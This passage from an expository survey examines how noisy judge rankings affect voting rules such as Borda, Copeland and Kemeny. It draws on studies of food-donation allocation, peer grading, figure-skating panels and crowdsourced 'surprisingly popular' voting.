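Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, met this problem while working with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that delivers donated food to organizations such as food pantries and housing authorities. Asking everyone concerned to vote on who should receive each donation would be impractical. Instead, donors, recipients, volunteers and employees each answered roughly 100 questions about which of two organizations should receive a donation, given facts such as the distance between donor and recipient. The researchers then trained a model for each person to predict how they would rank hundreds of possible recipients. The system combines these predicted rankings with a Borda count.

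The judges here are the people, and the noise comes from the models that predict their rankings. These models got about 90% of pairwise comparisons right. Kahng and colleagues assume that each predicted ranking follows a Mallows model centered on that person's true ranking, with the same φ for everyone. They think the Mallows model fits better here than in most applications because the predictions come from models trained on pairwise comparisons.

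An accuracy of 90% is not enough to determine φ, since items far apart in a person's ranking are easier to order than neighbors. The researchers therefore add a second number, κ. They treat the 90% as the chance of correctly ordering a person's first choice and the item in place κ. The same accuracy can then correspond to very different amounts of noise:

| κ | φ | Chance of ordering true neighbors correctly |
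|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 58% |
| 30 | 0.90 | 53% |
| 100 | 0.97 | 51% |

The assumption that errors are independent is harder to defend. All the models rely on the same few facts about each recipient, so leaving out a relevant fact could skew many people's predicted rankings in the same direction.

### A guarantee for large Borda leads

Let B(x) be item x's Borda score in the true profile and B′(x) its score in the noisy one. Kahng and colleagues prove that for any accuracy β above 1/2 and any ε above 0, there is a constant T with the following property. If s is at least T·κ·log κ and

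B(x)/n ≥ B(y)/n + 2s,

then B′(x) is greater than B′(y) with probability at least 1 − ε^n. Here 2s is the lead that x needs, in Borda points per judge. T depends only on β and ε, so the required lead doesn't grow with the number of items. The theorem holds for any true profile, however much the judges disagree.

The proof starts with a single judge. The chance that noise moves an item down by b or more places is at most φ^b/(1−φ), as Braverman and Mossel showed. For x's average score to fall by s, the judges' copies must together move x down by at least ns places. Any particular way of dividing those ns places among the judges has probability at most φ^(ns)/(1−φ)^n, because the judges' errors are independent. Multiplying this by a bound on the number of ways to divide them gives

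(2e · (n+ns−1)/(n−1) · φ^s/(1−φ))^n,

where e is about 2.718. The first fraction grows only in proportion to s, while φ^s shrinks exponentially, so a large enough s makes the expression in parentheses as small as desired. The same bound applies to the chance that y's average score rises by s. If x starts 2s ahead, y can catch up only if at least one of these two things happens. The last step replaces φ with an upper bound based on β and κ, which is where κ·log κ comes from.

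The guarantee is weak for short lists. With φ = 1/2, the formula is useful only if x leads by more than about 12.6 points per judge, but the largest possible lead with ten items is 9. With φ = 0.9, the lead must be about 160 points, which requires hundreds of items, as in the food-donation system.

### How noise overturns a majority

Kahng and colleagues prove that rules that follow pairwise majorities can fail even when every majority is large, meaning that its margin is at least a fixed share of n. For any φ between 0 and 1, any number of items from three up, and any small probability δ, every large enough n has a true profile whose majorities are all large and form a complete order, but whose noisy copy produces a different complete order with probability at least 1−δ. Every pairwise-majority consistent rule must then return different rankings for the originals and the copies.

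A three-item panel shows how this happens. Let φ = 1/2, and suppose 60% of the judges truly hold the ranking xyz and 40% hold yzx. Noise preserves the order of two neighbors with probability 2/3 and the order of two items two places apart with probability 16/21. Among the 60%, x and y are neighbors, but among the 40% they are two places apart. The expected share of copies with x above y is therefore

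0.6 · 2/3 + 0.4 · 5/21 = 49.5%.

| Pair | Share in the true profile | Expected share after noise |
|---|---|---|
| x over y | 60% | 49.5% |
| x over z | 60% | 59.0% |
| y over z | 100% | 66.7% |

The true majorities give the order x, y, z, while the majorities expected after noise give y, x, z. Borda puts y first in both cases. Its scores per judge are 1.4 for y and 1.2 for x before the noise, and 1.17 for y and 1.09 for x after it.

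The majority changes because errors are more likely to reverse a small preference than a large one. The chance that a preference survives minus the chance that it is reversed is 7/21 for neighbors and 11/21 for items two places apart. A judge who prefers y to x therefore has 11/7 the weight of a judge who prefers x to y, which is enough for the smaller group to win. Counting majorities in noisy copies thus gives extra weight to large gaps, much as Borda does.

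This noise would reverse any true majority for x of up to 61% on a panel of this kind. With ten items, if the majority ranks x first and y second while everyone else ranks y first and x last, the limit rises to almost 75%. But the 49.5% in the example is so close to half that the reversal becomes dependable only on very large panels. Normal approximations give these chances that the noisy copies reverse the original order of x and y:

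| Judges | Majority count | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 62% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 85% | almost 0 |

In principle, an organizer who knows φ and has a very large panel could correct for this. Linear equations relate the share of judges who truly hold each ranking to the expected share who report it, and the organizer could solve them for the true shares. This is realistic for three items, but with ten items there are more than 3.6 million unknowns.

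### Borda's order can flip too

The guarantee for Borda assumes a large lead measured in Borda points, while the negative theorem assumes large majorities. Kahng and colleagues acknowledge that the results are "not directly comparable", but conclude that Borda's measure is inherently more robust to random errors.

Noise can also reverse a small Borda lead. Suppose that, in their true rankings of ten items, 55% of judges put x first and y second, and the other 45% put y fifth and x sixth. Item x leads by 0.10 Borda points per judge. With φ = 1/2, noise shrinks the expected gap between the first and second items from 1 point to 0.66, but the gap between the fifth and sixth only to 0.87. Item y then leads by about 0.03 points per judge, so with enough judges Borda almost always ranks y above x. A majority is still expected to rank x above y, though it shrinks from 55% to 51.7%, because x and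 y are neighbors in every judge's true ranking.

Each family can therefore fail on profiles where the other is stable. But relative to the largest lead possible, noise can overturn much larger leads under majority rule than under Borda. With many items and φ = 1/2, noise can reverse a majority of nearly three to one, but by the Borda theorem it cannot reverse a Borda lead above a fixed number of points, however long the list.

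### What simulations find

Kahng and colleagues tested Borda with 100 simulated judges and 40 items, for φ from 0.1 to 0.9. They drew the judges' true rankings from a Mallows model, then repeatedly made noisy copies using the same φ. For each pair of items, they recorded how often Borda ordered the pair differently on the noisy copies than on the true rankings.

When all the true rankings came from a model with a single central order, Borda never reversed a pair for φ up to 0.3. At φ = 0.4, the error rate stayed under 1% for leads of every size. For the most vulnerable group of pairs, it reached about 10% at φ = 0.5 and close to 50% at φ = 0.9. The error rate fell quickly as the lead grew.

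The perfect results at low φ came from easy cases. φ controlled both the noise and the disagreement among the judges, so a low φ also made their true rankings very similar. At φ = 0.3, about 77% of judges truly prefer the better of two neighbors in the central order, and at least 64% of the noisy copies are expected to rank the pair the same way. A majority count would also rarely have reversed such a pair, but the experiment tested only Borda.

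In other runs, some judges' true rankings came from a model centered on the reverse order. When half the true rankings came from each model and φ was 0.4, the highest error rate rose from under 1% to around 40%. Many pairs were probably nearly tied in the true profile, so a little noise could reverse them.

*A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues, 2022) compared five rules under the same kind of noise. They generated elections with 100 voters and ten candidates, then measured how much noise it took before the original winner's chance of winning fell below 50%. Copeland's method tended to produce the most stable winners, followed by Borda, Bucklin, instant-runoff voting and plurality. Even when the original rankings were completely random, winners under Copeland, Borda and Bucklin withstood an average of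 about nine swaps of neighboring candidates per ranking, compared with four or five under instant-runoff voting and plurality.

Copeland is pairwise-majority consistent, so the negative theorem describes a worst case rather than typical behavior. However, the comparison covers only the winner, and a rule may keep the same winner but reorder the items below it.

A lead in points is also an imperfect guide to stability, which depends on how many small changes would reduce the lead, and by how much. *On the Robustness of Winners* (2020) reports simulated elections in which plurality winners with the same ten-vote lead differed by a factor of up to four in how much noise they could withstand. Boehmer and colleagues treated each Formula 1 race as a judge that ranks the drivers and found similar differences. The 2008 champion won by one point but remained the most likely winner even after many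 random swaps. The 2010 champion won by a larger margin, but a small amount of noise reduced his chance of winning to below half.

### Stability at the expense of information

Borda can give the same result on the noisy copies as on the originals without that result being good. A rule that gives the same order whatever the rankings is perfectly stable. On the 60/40 panel, Borda consistently puts y first although 60% of the judges truly prefer x. If the federation running the panel wants to follow the true majority, counting majorities is a better choice, despite being less stable. With 100 judges, it puts x above y in about 41% of noisy copies, compared with 24% for Borda.

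*Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting* (Heilman, 2022) requires each item to be equally likely to win when judges rank at random, which excludes rules that ignore the rankings. This requirement still allows one judge to act as a dictator and choose the winner alone. If noise replaces each ranking with a random one 1% of the time, a dictator's choice among three items changes only 0.7% of the time. The plurality winner in a large panel changes 6.6% of the time, because random rankings often produce a close result. Heilman therefore also requires every judge to have only a small influence on the outcome.

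Under these conditions, mathematicians conjecture that plurality is the most stable rule. Heilman conjectures that Borda is the most stable among rules that never elect an item that loses to every other by a majority, and proves this for three items when the noisy rankings have almost no connection to the originals. Simulations with 1% of rankings replaced at random gave these chances that the winner would change:

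| Rule | 3 items | 4 items |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 6.6% | 7.8% |
| Borda | 6.6% | 8.4% |
| Kemeny | 7.1% | 9.1% |
| Copeland | 11.7% | 15.9% |

Plurality is among the most stable rules here but was the least stable in the simulations by Boehmer and colleagues. The type of noise explains much of the difference. Mallows noise usually moves an item only a few places, which changes its Borda points slightly but can easily move it out of first place. With ten items, φ = 1/2 and random true rankings, the correlation between an item's original and noisy points from one judge is 0.80 under Borda and 0.44 under plurality. When noise replaces whole rankings, the two correlations are equal.

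A worst-case analysis also favors plurality. Procaccia, Rosenschein and Kaminka (2007), in *On the Robustness of Preference Aggregation in Noisy Environments*, start with the set of rankings whose winner is most likely to change, then swap a random pair of neighbors in one random judge's ranking. With *m* items, if a scoring rule's points drop at *a* of the *m*−1 steps between positions, the winner stays the same with probability at least 1 − *a*/(*m*−1). When the number of judges is a multiple of *m*, this worst-case probability is also at most 1 − *a*/*m*. With ten items, plurality and veto each have only one drop, so their winners stay the same at least 89% of the time. Borda has nine drops, so its guarantee is at most 10% when the number of judges is a multiple of ten.

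Plurality is safer in this sense because most swaps don't affect its result, including swaps that reflect real changes of opinion. In the profile that makes Borda look fragile, every item is tied, so almost any new information should arguably change the winner.

Boehmer and colleagues similarly argue that a narrow result should be fragile. In their example, 51 judges hold one ranking of ten items and 49 hold its exact reverse. The majority's first choice wins under all five of their rules. Under Copeland, the winner changes if two judges in the majority swap their top two items. Instant-runoff voting is likely to end in a contest between the items at opposite ends of the rankings, so small swaps rarely matter. The researchers count Copeland's sensitivity in its favor.

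A rule uses only the noisy copies of the judges' rankings, so an error affects its result exactly as the same change in a judge's real opinion would. Making the rule less sensitive to all errors therefore also makes it less sensitive to real opinions. A better compromise is a rule that responds weakly to changes that errors often cause and strongly to those they rarely cause. Borda does this quite well under Mallows noise, because a swap of neighbors, which is a common error, changes its totals very little, while a move from last place to first, which is a rare one, changes them a lot.

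### Judges who are unsure of their own rankings

An organizer could look for the ranking closest to the judges' true rankings, given the remaining uncertainty, instead of the result those true rankings would have produced. In *Optimal Aggregation of Uncertain Preferences*, Procaccia and Shah treat each judge's vote as a probability distribution over rankings and seek the ranking that minimizes the expected total Kendall tau distance to the judges' true rankings.

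The organizer provably needs only the probability that each judge prefers each item to each other item. Adding these probabilities across judges gives fractional pairwise counts, to which the organizer can apply the Kemeny rule. For example, a judge who is 70% sure of preferring x to y adds 0.7 to the count for x over y and 0.3 to the count for y over x. Judges therefore don't have to describe a distribution over all m! rankings of the m items, but finding the best ranking is still NP-hard.

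The same method works for noisy copies. If all true rankings were equally likely beforehand, a judge's true ranking, given the copy, follows a Mallows model centered on that copy, because Kendall tau distance is the same in both directions. Suppose 60% of the copies the organizer receives are xyz and 40% are yzx. The ranking with the smallest expected distance from the true ones is xyz, the Kemeny ranking of the copies, if φ is below about 0.38, and yxz, their Borda ranking, if the noise is greater.

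Procaccia and Shah prove more generally that when φ is close to 1, the best ranking minimizes a combination of the Kemeny and Borda objectives. A judge's preference between two items d places apart gets a weight proportional to 2d+1. The 2d is twice the difference in Borda points, and the 1 is the weight the preference would have in an ordinary majority vote. Neighbors get a weight of 3 and items two places apart a weight of 5, so on this panel y beats x by 0.4 · 5 to 0.6 · 3, or 2.0 to 1.8. This gives Borda a justification based on closeness to the judges' true rankings, rather than on agreement with its own earlier result.

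In theory, ignoring judges' uncertainty can lead to a poor combined ranking. Suppose half of the judges are certain of one ranking, while the other half have no idea but submit its reverse when they have to choose. Counting the submitted rankings equally produces a tie, and a rule may break it in favor of the reverse. The expected total distance from the judges' true rankings is then three times the minimum. Procaccia and Shah show that applying the Kemeny rule to the submitted rankings never exceeds this factor of three.

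The loss was much smaller on real rankings of university courses, films, skaters, sushi and T-shirt designs. The researchers added simulated uncertainty by replacing each ranking with a Mallows model and choosing φ at random for each judge. Ignoring the uncertainty increased the expected total distance by at most about 1% on average. But much of that total is disagreement that no ranking could avoid. After the researchers subtracted a lower bound on this unavoidable part, the best ranking often had no disagreement left, while the ranking that ignored uncertainty still had some.

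## Tests with partial rankings, sports judges and crowds

The comparisons so far mostly assume that every judge ranks every item. That is unrealistic for an online course with thousands of exam papers, where each student can read only a few. Partial rankings are also harder to interpret, because second place in a strong group may mean more than first place in a weak one.

### Students who grade each other

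In *ordinal peer grading*, each student ranks a small bundle of classmates' papers, and a rule combines these short rankings into one ranking of the whole class. *Aggregating partial rankings with applications to peer grading* (Caragiannis, Krimpas and Voudouris, 2014) studies schemes in which every student ranks k papers and every paper goes to k students. The students are the judges and their papers are the items, so n = m. In this version of Borda, a paper earns k points each time a student ranks it first, k−1 for second place, and so on down to 1.

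With small bundles, no rule is certain to recover the complete order, even if nobody makes a mistake. If two papers are neighbors in the true ranking and no student sees both, swapping them changes none of the submitted rankings. Each paper is compared with at most k(k−1) others, so a class of 1,000 would need bundles of at least 33 papers to cover every pair. A more realistic aim is to order a large share of the pairs correctly.

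Caragiannis and colleagues prove that the expected share of pairs that Borda orders correctly is at least 1−O(1/k) if students make no mistakes, organizers assign the papers at random and no two papers share more than one bundle. The expected share of wrong pairs is therefore at most a constant times 1/k. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the class, as long as the class is large compared with k². If papers can share several bundles, the guarantee weakens to 1−O(1/√k).

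The difference comes from how many different rivals each paper is compared with. A paper's total is k plus the number of times it beats a rival. If a share x of the class's papers are better, a random rival is worse with probability 1−x. With R different rivals, the share that the paper beats is typically within about √(x(1−x)/R) of 1−x, so luck in the draw is likely to reverse the order only of papers that are close in the true ranking. R is k(k−1) if no two papers are compared twice, but k−1 if the same k students all grade the same k papers. Under a normal approximation, the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order is about 0.44/√R.

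In simulations with about 1,000 students and bundles of eight papers, 5.8% of pairs were in the wrong order with random bundles and 15.7% with closed groups. The approximation gives 5.9% and 16.7%. The published guarantee is much weaker, with a constant of about 49, so it is uninformative for bundles of fewer than 50 papers.

The researchers also tested two rules that use comparisons between particular papers. *Random serial dictatorship* goes through the students in random order and copies each student's pairwise preferences, except those that contradict preferences already copied. It then orders any remaining pairs at random. The *Markov chain* rule uses a random walk between papers. Each step picks another paper at random and moves to it if more students ranked it above the current paper than below. The rule sorts papers by how much time the walk spends on each in the long run.

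The researchers added errors with a Mallows model in which each student had a different chance q of getting a single comparison right. Students with a higher q also wrote better papers. At a noise level of 30%, for example, q was equally likely to be anywhere between 70% and 100%. The table gives the percentage of pairs in the correct order with random bundles of eight.

| Noise level | Borda | Random serial dictatorship | Markov chain |
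|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.2 | 97.2 | 96.4 |
| 10% | 93.9 | 93.2 | 91.2 |
| 20% | 93.5 | 89.6 | 89.8 |
| 30% | 92.6 | 85.4 | 88.3 |
| 50% | 88.3 | 74.0 | 84.3 |

When students make no errors, serial dictatorship does better because it can link comparisons from different bundles. If one student puts A above B and another puts B above C, then A must be above C. But these links also spread mistakes, and a false comparison copied early can block many true ones. Borda records only how many rivals a paper beat, not which ones, so a student who swaps two neighbors changes each paper's total by just one point on a scale from 8 to 64. Even at 10% noise, when students get 95% of single comparisons right on average, Borda is slightly better.

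*A comparative analysis of rank aggregation methods* (Wang, Alfaro and Bengs, 2025) found a similar pattern when a machine-learning model replaced the judges. The model predicts the probability that each item should rank above each other item, and a rule turns these probabilities into a ranking that may contain ties. The researchers adapted Borda and Copeland to treat close scores or comparisons as ties. On standard benchmarks with incomplete information, these rules consistently outperformed the leading approximation to a version of the Kemeny rule that allows ties. Markov chains and other probabilistic methods were not competitive.

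### Does the full list of positions help?

Borda uses only the sum of a paper's positions. In *How effective can simple ordinal peer grading be?*, Caragiannis, Krimpas and Voudouris therefore looked for better rules that use the whole list of positions, such as 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 5 from six graders. With bundles of six, there are 462 possible lists but only 31 possible Borda totals.

The researchers prove that if students make no mistakes and the class is very large, no rule that ranks papers by their lists of positions orders more pairs correctly than Borda. A paper whose place in the class is x meets k(k−1) random rivals and beats each with probability 1−x. The probability of any particular list is therefore a constant times x^(losses) · (1−x)^(wins), and the Borda total already determines the number of wins. Knowing how those wins are divided among the bundles gives no further information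 about x, so the total is a sufficient statistic for it.

When students make mistakes, the full list can help. To find out what mistakes they make, the researchers ran two experiments at the University of Patras, with 136 students in 2015 and 241 in 2016. Each student ranked six invented exam papers whose correct order was known. The share who put the best paper first was 46% in 2015 and 62% in 2016, when students could prepare with the 2015 data.

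The researchers then calculated the best rule for each pattern of errors and compared it with Borda in simulated exams with 10,000 students. They also tried two artificial error patterns. One was a Mallows model with graders of varying skill. In the other, a grader sometimes gave a paper a random score instead of one based on its quality. The table shows the percentage of pairs in the correct order, for all pairs and for those that include a paper from the top tenth of the class.

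| Pattern of errors | All pairs: Borda | All pairs: best rule | Top tenth: Borda | Top tenth: best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patras 2015 | 79.6 | 80.0 | 87.2 | 87.6 |
| Patras 2016 | 85.0 | 85.7 | 90.0 | 91.7 |
| Mallows | 84.4 | 85.2 | 90.5 | 92.1 |
| Random scores | 76.8 | 77.9 | 83.6 | 87.1 |

Using the full list improved the overall result by about one percentage point at most, although it helped more at the top. The organizers can get most of this benefit without a large study. Under the Mallows pattern, a rule fitted to the errors of 100 graders ordered 85.0% of the pairs correctly.

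Under both artificial patterns, the best rules rank a paper with five first places and one last place above a paper with five first places and one second place. A lone last place is probably a blunder, whereas a second place may mean that the grader saw a better paper. No scoring rule can rank the papers this way, because last place never earns more points than second. But it would be hard to explain to a student that their paper would have ranked higher if one grader had put it last instead of second.

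### When some pairs rarely meet

Equal, random bundles help Borda in these tests because each paper is compared with a fair sample of the class's papers. If judges see very different groups of items, average position can be badly misleading. For example, suppose the true order is A, B, C, D and nobody makes a mistake. Sixty judges compare only A and B, another sixty compare only C and D, and ten judges compare each of the other four pairs. B comes first in 20 of its 80 comparisons, and C comes first in 60 of its 80. Average position therefore puts C ahead of B, although all ten judges who compared the two preferred B.

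Fotakis and colleagues study this problem with the *selective Mallows model*. Each judge ranks a subset of the items, with errors that follow a Mallows model for those items alone. Two items that are far apart in the true ranking are therefore as hard to order as neighbors if the judge sees nothing between them. With φ = 1/2, a judge who sees only the best and worst of 100 items reverses them one time in three, while a judge who ranks all 100 almost never does.

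For each item, their "positional estimator" counts how many others rank above it in at least half of the rankings that contain both, then sorts the items by this count. Despite its name, it doesn't use the positions that judges give the items. It is essentially Copeland's method applied to partial rankings, and it gives the correct order in the example with A, B, C and D.

The number of judges needed depends on what share of them see each pair of items. If that share is at least p for every pair, then on the order of ln(m/ε)/(p(1−φ)²) judges are enough to recover the true ranking with probability 1−ε. Halving p therefore doubles the number of judges. Simulations with 20 items showed the same growth. Fotakis and colleagues also prove that, for some choices of subsets, every rule needs at least on the order of 1/p judges.

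Their proof extends the one for complete rankings and needs the same correction to its constant. With ten items, φ = 1/2 and ε = 0.05, the corrected guarantee requires 123 judges if each ranks every item, as before. If each judge ranks only five items, and every pair appears equally often, it requires about 550 judges. If each compares only two, it requires about 5,500. All three cases require about 5,500 pairwise comparisons in total, so longer rankings reduce the number of judges only because each ranking contains more comparisons.

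When the full list is long, ranking only the top t items takes fewer judges than ranking all of them. For fixed φ and t large compared with 1/p, the number of judges needed is on the order of ln(t/ε)/p + ln(m/ε)/(p²t). The first term is for ordering the top items and the second is for finding them. The second term shrinks as t grows, because a longer shortlist leaves more room for error in the items' estimated places.

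### Simulated skating judges

Truchon and Gordon (2007), in *Statistical Comparison of Aggregation Rules for Votes*, tested two official figure-skating rules on simulated panels of three and nine judges. Each judge ranked every skater, but found skaters easier to compare when they were further apart in the true ranking. For skaters d places apart, the odds of a correct comparison were

e^(α+β(d−1)) to 1.

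Here α sets how accurately a judge compares neighboring items, and β sets how quickly accuracy improves with distance. As in Condorcet's procedure, judges whose comparisons formed a cycle started again. With β = 0 this is the Mallows model, under which the Kemeny ranking is most likely, and with β = α it is the Spearman model, under which the Borda ranking is most likely. The choice of β therefore largely determines which of the two rules does better.

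The official rules use different information:

- The *1994 rule*, in use from at least 1982 until 1998, is the Bucklin rule, based on median positions, with two further tie-breaks. The first adds up the positions from judges who gave the skater the median position or better, and the second adds up all positions. The rule needs only the position matrix.
- The *1998 rule*, in use at the 2002 Olympics, is Copeland's method, except that a tie counts as a win. It separates skaters with equal scores by Borda score, so it needs only pairwise counts.

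The next table ranks the four rules by the average number of reversed pairs in their results for nine judges and six skaters. A tie between two skaters counts as half a reversal.

| Accuracy for skaters 1, 2 and 3 places apart | Rules from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 75%, 75%, 75% | 1998, Kemeny, 1994, Borda |
| 73%, 79%, 83% | 1998, Kemeny, 1994, Borda |
| 75%, 88%, 95% | Borda, 1994, 1998, Kemeny |
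| 60%, 80%, 92% | Borda, 1994, 1998, Kemeny |

The 1998 rule and Kemeny gave similar results throughout because both follow the majorities whenever these are consistent. The 1994 rule fell between them and Borda. Judges probably find skaters who are far apart in the ranking much easier to compare, and if so, these simulations favor Borda over both official rules.

Panel size changed the result too. With three judges and accuracies of 75%, 88% and 95%, Borda did worst with up to five skaters but best with eight or more. With so few judges and skaters, many Borda totals are equal, which probably explains the poor results.

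Truchon and Gordon also varied how they penalized mistakes. Giving more weight to errors near the top of the ranking hardly affected which rules did best, but squaring the number of skaters wrongly placed above each skater did. On the three-judge panels, Borda then had the lowest average penalty, even though its ranking was wrong more often than any other rule's. This was largely because squaring treats ties leniently. Most of Borda's errors were ties between neighbors, each counted as half a mistake, which squaring reduces to a quarter.

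A rule that finds the most likely ranking using the correct α and β nearly always did best. It tolerated some error in β, but the researchers had to check every possible ranking, which limited them to seven skaters. The judges' skill also mattered. When each of nine judges had a 90% chance of getting a comparison right, the rules returned a wrong ranking less than 1% of the time, with one exception. At 60%, every rule was wrong more than half the time, even with three skaters.

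### The mistakes people make

Simulations cannot show which error model describes real judges. In *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting*, Mao, Procaccia and Chen compared voting rules using workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They concluded that people's errors can differ from what popular theoretical models predict. The Guide to Experiments in COMSOC, a catalogue of voting experiments, lists 40 profiles from their puzzle task, each with four items and about 20 voters.

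Rules based on an inaccurate model can still be useful. Mao, Procaccia and Chen report in *Social Choice for Human Computation* that more complex rules, which have guarantees under simple error models, significantly outperformed basic ones on Mechanical Turk.

The Patras experiments offer a more specific test of the Mallows model. In 2016, 62% of the students put the best of six papers first, which implies a φ of about 0.38 if they were all equally skilled. Roughly one of the 241 students should then have put the best paper last, and roughly one should have put the worst paper first. In fact, four put the best paper last and seven put the worst paper first.

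A mixture of good and poor graders fits these numbers better. If students' chances of getting a single comparison right are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, about 63% of them would put the best paper first and 2.5%, or six students in 241, would put it last. This matters for the choice of rule because Borda gives extreme mistakes a lot of weight. It also suggests organizers should find out how much their judges differ, as well as their average accuracy.

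### Asking judges to predict the other judges

Poor judges do more harm if they share a misconception. Suppose 65% of people believe São Paulo is the capital of Brazil and 35% know it isn't. A rule that uses only the votes can't distinguish this from a question on which 65% of people are right.

In 2017, Dražen Prelec and colleagues proposed also asking people to predict how others will answer, then choosing the answer that is more popular than predicted. In the example, people who believe that São Paulo is the capital might expect 90% of others to agree. Those who know it isn't may realize that the mistake is common and expect 60% to make it. On average, people then predict that 79.5% will say yes. Only 65% do, so the method correctly chooses "no", the *surprisingly popular* answer.

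In *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences*, Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2024) extended this idea to long rankings. They asked 432 Mechanical Turk workers about 36 countries' populations, 36 films' box-office earnings and 36 paintings' auction prices. Each question showed five items, and workers picked the best item, approved the top two or three, or ranked all five, depending on the format. In most formats they also predicted other workers' answers. Each combination of items and format received 16 responses.

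The researchers tried two ways to use the predictions. *Partial-SP* corrects the result for each group of five items, then combines the groups with an ordinary voting rule. *Aggregated-SP* combines the votes first, then uses the predictions to correct the order of each pair. They compared both methods with Borda, Copeland and two other rules that use votes alone.

Partial-SP came closest to the true rankings. Aggregated-SP beat the ordinary rules except for the Schulze method, which uses chains of majorities to resolve cycles and did as well as Aggregated-SP without any predictions. Partial-SP's advantage was especially large for paintings, whose prices few people are likely to know. It worked about as well when workers approved two items and predicted the two that others would approve as when they ranked all five and predicted a full ranking.

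The design limits how far these results apply elsewhere. The items in each question were six places apart in the true ranking, so workers never compared neighboring items. They also never compared any of the top six items with each other, so even perfect answers would leave the order of those six to chance. An organizer who doesn't know the true ranking cannot choose such evenly spaced groups.

Hosseini and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of the method recovers the order of a group of items if there are enough judges and enough of them are experts. The required number of judges depends on the size of the group rather than directly on the length of the full list. For groups of five and a 5% chance of failure, the formula requires at least 1,950 judges per group, while the experiment had 16 responses per question.

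They argue that when experts are a minority, no method of combining votes alone can recover the truth. That is correct if the other judges share a misconception, as in the São Paulo example, but not if they are merely less accurate. In the model they fitted to their own data, fewer than 20% of the workers are experts, but everyone's answers are centered on the same true ranking, with larger errors for the non-experts. The majority is then still expected to be right about each pair, so an ordinary rule would order the items in each group correctly given enough responses. The experiment doesn't establish whether the predictions helped because the workers shared misconceptions or because 16 responses were too few for their separate errors to cancel out.
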